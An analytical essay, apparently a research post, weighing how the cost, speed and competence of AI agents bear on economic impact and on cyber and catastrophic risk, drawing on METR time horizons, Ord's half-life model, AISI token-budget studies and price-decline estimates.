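Only nine of the 43 security experts the team approached took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed considerably about quantities such as the number of attackers, and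 disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

No data connect solving a hacking puzzle with the number of people who become criminals, so the experts had to estimate that link. The link is especially weak for phishing, which had the largest increase, because neither benchmark tests whether a system can deceive people. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, the total is sixteen times too high.

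The team also assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard on the AI and that defenders would not improve their defences in response. Those are two of the circumstances that Narayanan and Kapoor think matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They publish the figures partly so that experts can see which ones they disagree about, which is hard when somebody just calls a risk "high".

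### Price and speed as missing inputs

Each of the three measures has a place in the damage formula. Cheaper AI should increase the number of attackers and attempts, faster AI should leave defenders less time to limit the damage, and more competent AI should complete more of the steps. But the only fact about the AI that goes into the network is the hardest task it solved, which measures competence. If the price of running a model fell by 90% and its hardest task stayed the same, the estimate wouldn't change. The experts may have had cheap, fast systems in mind when they answered, but nobody can adjust their answers for a new price without asking them again.

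Expected harm is what people ultimately want to know, but it can't replace cost, speed and competence because they have to estimate it from those measures and from facts about access and defence. Estimating it looks feasible for common cybercrime, because researchers can check their estimates against each year's losses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI risk probabilities is less convincing there, since a record of similar events exists, even if AI's effect on it is uncertain.

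Their objection is much stronger for catastrophes. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, and they acknowledge that their method works poorly for rare, extreme losses and for attacks that nobody has tried before. An attack with no precedent has a baseline of zero, and doubling or tripling zero still gives zero, so the experts would have to guess the starting numbers too. For such dangers, the indirect method seems the most sensible use of risk estimates, because a rough estimate may show which capabilities to test for even when it is far too uncertain to base a release decision on. Narayanan and Kapoor plan something similar. In the guide, they describe a project to detect when AI agents reach the capability thresholds for major effects in different fields, which they call necessary but not always sufficient.

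## Can money or time make up for competence?

If more money or time could always make up for what an AI system can't do, cost, speed and competence would amount to one measure. A weak system could do anything a strong one can, given enough attempts, and people worried about catastrophe would only need to track prices. But if a weak system can't do certain tasks on any budget, falling prices won't show when AI becomes able to do them.

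Everyone agrees that spending more helps to some extent. The disagreement is about how far it goes.

### Two tries with a cheaper model

The simplest way to spend more is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download and run. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% (Amazon, 2026). Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task. Amazon's cloud division says Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If so, Opus 5.5 would have taken about 50 minutes and cost about $14 per task.

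Two independent tries with Ergo would succeed 88% of the time, for a fifth of the price of one try with Opus 5.5. They would also finish sooner, even if run one after the other. Ten such tries would cost the same as one with Opus 5.5 and would leave one task in 40,000 unsolved.

That last number is hard to believe, because the GPT-5 agent described earlier solved some tasks every time and others never, and Ergo probably does too. Suppose Ergo always solves half the tasks, never solves a fifth, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. Its average on one try is still 65%, but a second try raises that only to 72.5%, and no number of tries can raise it above 80%.

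METR's data on other systems show the same pattern. When an AI system attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites this comparison from Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of the data.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. If a program can check each attempt, this costs almost nothing. Otherwise, take the earlier example in which checking costs $20 and a person would do the task for $100. If a person does every task that the model fails, the average cost of a finished task is

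Ergo: $1.41 + $20 + 0.346 × $100 ≈ $56

Opus 5.5: $14.10 + $20 + 0.147 × $100 ≈ $49

So the model that costs ten times as much per attempt is cheaper to use. With the invented mix of tasks above, if Ergo got a second try before turning to the person, its total cost would still be about $56, because the extra checking would cancel the saving.

The price gap also varies from job to job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien had both models prepare notes from a podcast transcript. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, a three- to fivefold difference. Both took about 3.7 minutes, and Opus 5.5 produced 32 verified links, compared with Ergo's 20. A single job is weak evidence about the average saving, but it is a reason not to assume a tenfold saving everywhere.

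Ergo falls further behind on harder work. It solved 20.5% of a set of tasks that Amazon calls "Ultra Long Horizon", while Opus 5.5 solved 60.1%. Four independent tries would close that gap too, but independence is probably least safe to assume here, because a model that fails four out of five long tasks likely lacks something that several of them need.

### Ord's half-life

How quickly does the number of tries grow as tasks get longer? The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human work. Its success rate then falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays. On a task that takes a person t hours,

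chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

On average the agent needs 2^(t/h) tries for each success. If longer attempts cost proportionally more, and somebody spots failures for free, the spending per success grows as

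t × 2^(t/h)

The assumption about price is roughly right. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared hacking and software tasks and found that the computing an agent needs rises nearly in proportion to the time a person needs. A task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens.

Ord's is not the only curve that fits METR's results. A Weibull curve lets the failure rate change during a task:

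chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests dropping the idea of a chain of steps. It treats the agent and the task as opponents, like two chess players, with the task's length as its rating. The agent's chance of success is then h / (h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is METR's curve with its slope, β, set to 1.

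The table applies all three to an agent with a four-hour horizon, assuming that an attempt costs $5 for each hour a person would need and that a person charges $100 an hour. (What real agents cost per hour is a separate dispute, which Ord has also studied.)

| Task length | Person | Half-life | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | 2 tries, $40 | 2 tries, $40 | 2 tries, $40 |
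| 8 hours | $800 | 4 tries, $160 | 2.9 tries, $114 | 3 tries, $120 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | 16 tries, $1,280 | 4.9 tries, $393 | 5 tries, $400 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 1,024 tries, $204,800 | 16 tries, about $3,200 | 11 tries, $2,200 |

On the half-life model, money is a poor substitute for competence. The agent is cheaper than the person for tasks up to about 17 hours. Cutting its price a hundredfold would extend that to 44 hours, but so would raising its horizon from four hours to ten. That increase would take less than five months if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. On the difficulty-rating model, the same price cut would make the agent worth using on tasks of up to 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for long projects, for which there is the least data.

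### Which curve is right?

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly a half. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio between a quarter and a sixth, which would fit a Weibull curve with κ between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after a new analysis of METR's data found κ below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At those values, if a person and an agent both had a four-hour horizon, the person would finish a 40-hour task about one time in five and the agent one time in 16.

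The curves also differ at high success rates. The 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and Ord thinks we can't tell from the data which curve is better.

In 2025 Ord noticed a problem with reading κ this way, and Zhao later worked it out in detail. If some tasks suit an agent better than others, its average results can make it look as though it becomes more reliable as it goes along, even when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all four-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and each kind follows the half-life rule exactly. The average is 50%. On eight-hour tasks the chances are 81% and 1%, so the average is 41%, well above the 25% that the half-life model predicts from the four-hour average.

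This matters a lot to anyone paying for retries. An average success rate of 41% suggests that a task needs two or three tries, but one is usually enough for the tasks that suit the agent, and the others need 100 each. The estimates in the table's Weibull and difficulty-rating columns may therefore be far too optimistic for the tasks an agent is bad at, even if both curves fit the averages perfectly.

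Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao found no sign in them that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The risk may even rise for some of the strongest models. But that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as the same hour on its own.

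Zhao tested this assumption on two small open models and found that it did not hold. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B had to work through a chain of simple sums, each using the result of the last. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the chain had 48, even though those first 24 steps were identical. In a later experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are toy problems and may not resemble a week of programming, but the results suggest that length alone can cause errors.

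Splitting a long task into parts and checking each one may reduce errors and repeated attempts. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level for short chains. On the half-life model, an agent with a four-hour horizon needs 16 tries at a 16-hour task, or 256 hours' worth of attempts. If somebody can split the task into four equal parts and check each one before the next begins, each part takes two tries and the total is 32 hours' worth.

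So money can make up for much more missing competence when the work can be split into pieces and each piece can be checked reliably. Splitting and checking the work still take competence, but that competence may come from a person or another program rather than the agent.

### What a bigger budget buys

Starting a task again is a rather wasteful use of computing. An agent can also use more computing to plan, test its work and repair mistakes within one attempt.

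More money or time can help a lot. AISI tested models on hacking puzzles with limits on the number of tokens they could use. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. With the lower limit, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so spending twenty times as much on tokens had about the same effect as 13 months of progress.

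The larger budget of 50 million tokens is affordable. It would cost between $200 and $1,000 at Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A safety test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would show only what an attacker could do with $50 or less.

Newer models gain more from extra computing. In one AISI exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across two such attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget was multiplied by ten, with no plateau in the range tested.

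On other kinds of work, performance levels off much sooner. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gains compared with the largest token budget in common use.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | New budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
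| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The most striking case is HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model giving medical advice can't do this. The small gains on the software tests are weaker evidence that extra computing helps little, because the usual budgets for those tests were already large.

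The mathematics results are more informative about competence, though they cover only 12 problems. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly continued to improve. Both generations had the same budget and tools, so the difference came from how well they could use them. Past its plateau, an old model is much like Vinge's dog, in that more time to think doesn't help it.

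Spending more money brings a system closer to the limit of its competence, while a better model raises that limit. Testers often stop when more spending would still improve the results, so a small budget explains part of the apparent lack of competence.

Similar limits appear when agents do AI research. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models through further training. Extra tokens improved results on easy benchmarks, although on one, school arithmetic, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the budget. On a hard mathematics competition, roughly 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The paper concludes that extra tokens bring "more refinement, not better decisions" when a task needs a strategy the agent didn't start with.

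### One long attempt or several short ones

A user with a fixed budget can spend it on one long attempt or on several shorter ones in parallel. Parallel attempts can run at the same time, so adding more of them raises the cost but not the wait, whereas extending a single attempt raises both.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) worked out when each is better. It used 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, where a program can score every attempt. The baseline was a system that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. If one copy of this system makes ten attempts and another makes one, the first copy will produce the best of the eleven ten times out of eleven. Odds of ten to one equal 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget.

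Several of the four agents tested, which included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, beat that rate at first, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. Their gains then slowed, and by 100 million tokens all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. After that, starting over gained more points than continuing.

The best plan was therefore to use a few sessions of medium length. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. This scored 264 points higher than one long session, which means winning about 82% of the time, and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

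In one programming contest, the agents levelled off during runs of up to three days, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues think the contestants were still learning about the problem after the agents had stopped. These contestants were among the best in the world, so an average programmer might not have caught up. If agents learned to keep improving in the same way, extra time could make up for a lack of competence much more than it does now.

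The kind of task matters as well. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on tests made up only of questions, and least when an agent works in a computer environment that changes as the agent works. Starting over there probably throws away useful progress.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its success rate by 25.2 points if the testers told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points if they didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user who doesn't know the right answer, because it counts a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and the user would still have to pick that one out. On the medical test, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

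### Paying for speed

A cheaper model isn't always slower. In Amazon's test, Ergo was cheaper, faster and more accurate than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. But for a given model, faster output may cost extra.

Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo at its standard speed of more than 400 tokens a second. A turbo mode produces 2,200 tokens a second, but The Rundown AI reports that Amazon hasn't announced a price for it. We can still estimate what turbo mode would be worth to a buyer.

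Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour waits while Ergo works on a 14.3-minute task. The wait costs about $24, compared with $1.41 for the model. If Ergo spends all that time producing tokens, turbo mode cuts the wait to 2.6 minutes and saves $19.50, so it would be worth paying almost 15 times the standard price. If Ergo spends half the time running tests, which turbo mode doesn't speed up, the saving is about $9.75 and turbo mode is worth about eight times the standard price.

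None of this would let Ergo solve a task that it can't solve at standard speed. Somebody who wants ten independent attempts doesn't need turbo mode, because all ten can run at once. Turbo mode is most useful for long serial work with a deadline, such as stopping an attack on a network before it spreads. A firm that leaves its agents running overnight, or a criminal who is in no hurry, has little reason to pay for it.

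## Are the most capable systems becoming cheaper or dearer than people?

The comparison of retries above assumed that an agent costs $5 for each hour a person would need to do the task. If the real figure for the best systems is nearer 50 cents, firms can afford those systems as soon as they exist. If it is $500, the time horizon will be much longer than the tasks most people would pay an agent to do.

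The price of a fixed level of ability, such as a given score on a science test, has fallen very fast. We can't infer from that what the best system of the day costs, because each year's best system is a different one and does harder work.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed measuring the best systems like this:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon

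The hours are those a person would need for the task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour. If horizons and the cost of a task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, each new record costs more per hour than the last. Ord compares such records to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

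METR couldn't simply provide the costs, because its spending limits are generous and exceed what a model needs by different amounts for different models. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that shows the horizon each model reached at different levels of spending. For human engineers, a task twice as long costs about twice as much, but the agents' horizons rise quickly with spending at first and then level off.

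Ord marked two points on each agent's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a cut-off Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary.

At their most cost-effective task lengths, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for an engineer. They cost far more on tasks closer to their limits. Grok 4's cost rises to $13 an hour. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, using o3 for a task of that length would cost $525, compared with $180 for an engineer, and o3 would fail half the time.

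Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points. Ord took this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable increases in spending. If so, practical uses of AI would fall further behind the trend each year.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model, and he suspected that the curves for OpenAI's models were several times too high. He had data for only a few models. He also plotted hourly cost against horizon rather than release date, so the rise in hourly cost over time is an inference.

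### A bigger bill or a bigger task?

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, pointed out that the cost of running the best agents can rise because they do larger tasks or because they use more compute on tasks of the same size. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $4 this year, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32 next year. If an engineer charges $120 an hour, both agents cost a thirtieth as much as the engineer, and costs could keep rising this way indefinitely. But if the successor needed $960 for the eight-hour task, it would cost as much as the engineer, and another improvement of that kind would make it more expensive.

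Headlines about AI spending have the same problem, because the size of a bill doesn't show how much work it bought. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $120 an hour, that would pay 24 engineers for an eight-hour day. If the agents cost 3% as much as people for the same work, it would buy the work of about 800 engineers.

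Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from AI systems completing longer tasks at a steady cost relative to people, though the charts in his post illustrated this with invented data. He noted exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably took much more computing relative to human cost.

Ord replied in the comments that a new model can be better than an old one at every budget and still have a more expensive sweet spot and saturation point. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from cutting agents off early. An agent that knows it has $5 to spend may work quite differently from one that expects a large budget and gets stopped at $5, so the curves probably understate what agents can do on a small budget. Ord conceded this, which is significant because all of his hourly costs come from those curves.

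### Woodruff's reply

Anders Woodruff, a fellow at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Ord in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He used METR's records of individual runs to estimate each run's cost from its token count and public prices, then divided that by the human cost of the same task. For each leading model, he selected the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. The median cost ratio was about 3% for current models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

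Woodruff thinks Ord got such different numbers because of how the chart works:

1. METR sets a spending limit that applies to every task, and counts a run as a failure if it hasn't finished by then.
2. It fits the horizon to the results on all the tasks, including those much longer than the horizon.
3. Once the limit passes about $10, most of GPT-5's extra successes are on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Those successes raise the fitted curve, and the 50% horizon moves up with it.
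4. Ord divides the limit by the horizon. The limit has to be high enough to pay for the long tasks, but the horizon is a good deal shorter than they are.

Ord's method calculates hourly cost by dividing the spending limit by the time horizon, but a typical successful run can cost much less than the limit. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, yet the chart shows a horizon in that range only when the limit is more than $10. With a horizon of 1.6 hours, Ord's method gives over $6 an hour, while the median run works out at about 80 cents an hour. Woodruff calculated that the method overstates the typical hourly cost by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. An error that varies so much between models could easily create or hide a trend.

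The criticism looks right insofar as a spending limit can be higher than the amount actually spent. So o3's $350 an hour is better read as the budget someone would have to allow than as the cost of a typical task.

Woodruff also tested directly whether spending explains the growth in horizons. He set a cap, such as a quarter of what a person would cost, and looked for the longest tasks at which

chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap ≥ 50%

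Since 2024, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no spending cap and with every cap tested, down to a thirty-second of the human cost. If high spending had been driving the growth, a tight cap should have slowed it noticeably.

### What the 3% leaves out

The main weakness of the 3% figure, as Woodruff acknowledges, is that models may succeed mostly at tasks that happen to be cheap. Suppose an agent tries ten two-hour tasks. It solves five for $5 each and gives up on the other five, which would need $500 each. The successes cost 2% of an engineer's pay, but nobody could get all ten tasks done at that price. There are signs of this in the data, where successful runs on longer tasks had lower cost ratios than those on shorter ones, probably because the few long tasks that models could manage were unusually cheap.

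Including the failed runs raised the figures for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they fail. It made little difference to most other models, and there was still no upward trend. There was also no upward trend at the 80% horizon, where models succeed at most of the tasks and leaving out failed runs matters less.

The test with spending caps is more convincing because a task that costs too much counts as a failure. But the longest tasks have few successes from which to estimate how often a success is affordable, and some models drop out under the tightest caps.

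The prices are also rough. Input and output tokens are priced differently, but METR's data gives only the total number of tokens in a run, so Woodruff assumed an even split. METR also used different software to run different models. These errors don't matter much if they turn 3% into 6%, but they would matter if they had grown or shrunk steadily from one model to the next.

The 3% figure is much lower than the cost per success. Suppose half of the attempts at a two-hour task fail, failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and an engineer spends twelve minutes checking each attempt. Each success then costs 26% of what a person would be paid for the task, and most of that is wages for checking.

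### When people become the better buy

In July, METR (2026) published a different kind of cost data and proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is better value than the person only when the budget is below that level.

The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% cut took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and let them work for up to five days.

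GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up when rechecked. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which gives them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. So a sponsor with $1,000 to spend on the speedrun might do well to use Opus 4.8, while one with $10,000 would do better to hire a person after spending the first few thousand dollars on the model.

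This result supports part of Ord's case, because agents went from cheaper than people to more expensive as the budget grew. But newer models stayed competitive up to larger budgets than older ones did, which is the reverse of what he feared. The work was also unusual. People had already found most of the easy improvements, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 expensive chips. The dollar figures also depend heavily on the estimate of what people would cost. Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120 if a 1% improvement by a person costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

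METR's results don't cover the models that came out that summer. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic says Opus 5 performs twice as well as Opus 4.8 on one difficult test, at a lower cost per task.

The best system often costs much more than one that performs almost as well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks in June and July. Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 a task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Opus 4.7 therefore cost more than five times as much for a score about 2% higher.

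### The price of a fixed level of ability

The evidence is much clearer for a buyer who only needs what last year's best system could do. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results and old price lists saved by the Internet Archive to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They looked mainly at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

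| Test | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 would mean that the price rose, so the software data are consistent with no fall at all. Abilities seem to get cheaper fastest when they are new. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

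An earlier Epoch AI study put the fall at between 10 and 1,000 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues got lower numbers partly because they counted the whole cost of taking the test, while the earlier study used the price per token, which doesn't reflect how many more tokens reasoning models use. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.3 a year. They attribute a further factor of about 3 to better algorithms, using models that anyone can download, which leave sellers little room for a markup. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that this is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient.

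Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses similar numbers in a reply to Ord. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5 to 10 times a year, departing from Epoch AI's older estimate, which left out reasoning models. In one example, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

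The price of reaching any given score was falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the record score was rising by 3 to 18 times a year. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, reaching the record costs ten times more.

This is better evidence for Ord than his own chart. The questions on these tests don't get longer from year to year, so when the record-holding model costs more to run on them, it also costs more relative to what a person would charge. But only five to seven models per test held the record, and the effect varies by test. On the science test, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. On the mathematics and software tests, holding the cost fixed made much less difference, which fits Woodruff's results on software.

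### How long new abilities stay expensive

If a system costs R times as much as a person when it first manages a task, and the price then falls by a factor of f every year, then

years until it costs the same as a person = log R / log f

| Cost when the ability first appears | Wait if prices fall 5-fold a year | Wait if prices fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of a person's | none | none |
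| 3 times a person's | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months |

Woodruff's estimate belongs in the first row. He thinks we can already use the time horizon to work out roughly when AI will do a software task cheaply. Ord's figure for o3 belongs in the second row, and even if it were correct, the wait for a lower price would be short. Epoch AI's example belongs further down the table. In it, rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

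Ord's argument is stronger if the starting price keeps rising. Suppose each year's best system initially costs three times as much, relative to people, as the previous year's, and each system's price then falls tenfold a year. Once the best systems start out costing more than people, the wait for a new system to become as cheap as people grows by almost six months every year.

Prices may also fall more slowly than the rate assumed in the table. Epoch AI warns that developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and that these cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. There may also be a size below which no model can do long, varied work well. A firm that needs reliable results could therefore wait longer for a cheap model than it would expect from benchmark scores.

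The length of the wait also matters for safety. If new abilities start out expensive, only rich organisations can use them at first, and defenders have some time to prepare before everyone else can. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that if performance depends on heavy computing at the time of use, the first human-level systems would cost more and a developer could run fewer copies of them. That would weaken Karnofsky's argument from numbers, at least for a while. If Woodruff is right, there is no such interval, and the first system able to do something dangerous will be cheap on the day it comes out. (Some buyers wouldn't care about the price in either case.)

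### Data that would settle it

METR could probably resolve most of this by plotting hourly cost against release date for a larger set of models, as Ord asked, but only if it used the actual bills for individual runs, including failures, at the prices of the time. It would also have to tell the agents their budgets in advance and repeat the tests at several budgets, so that the curves showed the best an agent can do for the money. If the lowest cost of succeeding half the time on tasks at a model's horizon kept rising as a share of human pay, Ord would be right about the trend even though his method was wrong. If the share stayed near 3%, the bills would be rising only because the tasks were longer.

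The tasks are another obstacle. Cotra described METR's older set as nearly saturated, and uncertainty in the horizon carries over to any hourly cost calculated from it. If a run at Opus 4.6's horizon cost $100, METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours would put the hourly cost between about $1.50 and $19. The longer tasks that METR added in November should narrow that range if METR publishes what each attempt cost and how long people took to check the results.

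## Do economic impact and catastrophe follow the same measure?

A firm that can hire an engineer cares a lot whether an AI agent costs 3% or 300% as much as the engineer, but someone who can't hire an engineer at any price only needs to know whether the agent can do the job and whether they can afford it.

Suppose an AI system can produce a difficult technical design for $1 million, and human specialists would do it for $100,000. No firm would use the system at that price. But if the design is for a weapon, the specialists may all refuse to work for a particular state. That state would then need the system to get the design, and most states can afford $1 million. If the price falls tenfold a year, firms will start buying the system about a year after the state could have used it, so sales figures would be a poor warning of the danger.

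### Totals and single successes

Economic impact and catastrophe also depend on the number of users in different ways. Roughly,

economic gain = number of uses × average gain per use

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the earlier formula for retries, where n is now the number of people who try to cause one with the system's help and p is each person's chance of success. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1%. If neither the system nor the people using it can do one necessary step, p is zero, and the chance of a catastrophe stays zero however many people try. The economic gain hardly depends on that step. A system that saves each of 10,000 ordinary users $50 a day is worth $500,000 a day whether or not it can do the step.

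Once p is above zero, price starts to matter. If a lower price brings in ten times as many attackers, the chance of a disaster rises from 1% to almost 10%. So this kind of catastrophe seems to depend on competence until some system can do every step, and then on cost as well.

The formula treats the attackers as independent, which may be wrong if they all rely on the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model can do the hardest step, and that if it can, each attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Each attacker's overall chance is still one in a million. But the chance of a disaster is now 0.6% with 10,000 attackers and 1% with 100,000. Adding more attackers can't raise it above 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the model can't do the step for any of them.

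Economic impact and catastrophe don't always follow different measures. Researchers need to discover a new drug only once, so much of the economic value of research depends on competence too. The harm from fraud adds up over many small successes, and so would a takeover by sheer numbers of the kind Karnofsky describes.

### Office work and profits

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's November report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was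 flat at 37%.

(More employees than businesses use AI, perhaps because a share of businesses counts a two-person plumbing firm as much as a bank. Some employees also use AI without waiting for their employer to decide.)

These numbers look low beside what AI could do by then. The best public models could finish software tasks about a working week long. Eisele (2026) mentions in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that a research version of Claude proved in November that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Time horizons grow about tenfold a year at the rate Faisal reports, yet the share of companies that saw an effect on profit hardly moved.

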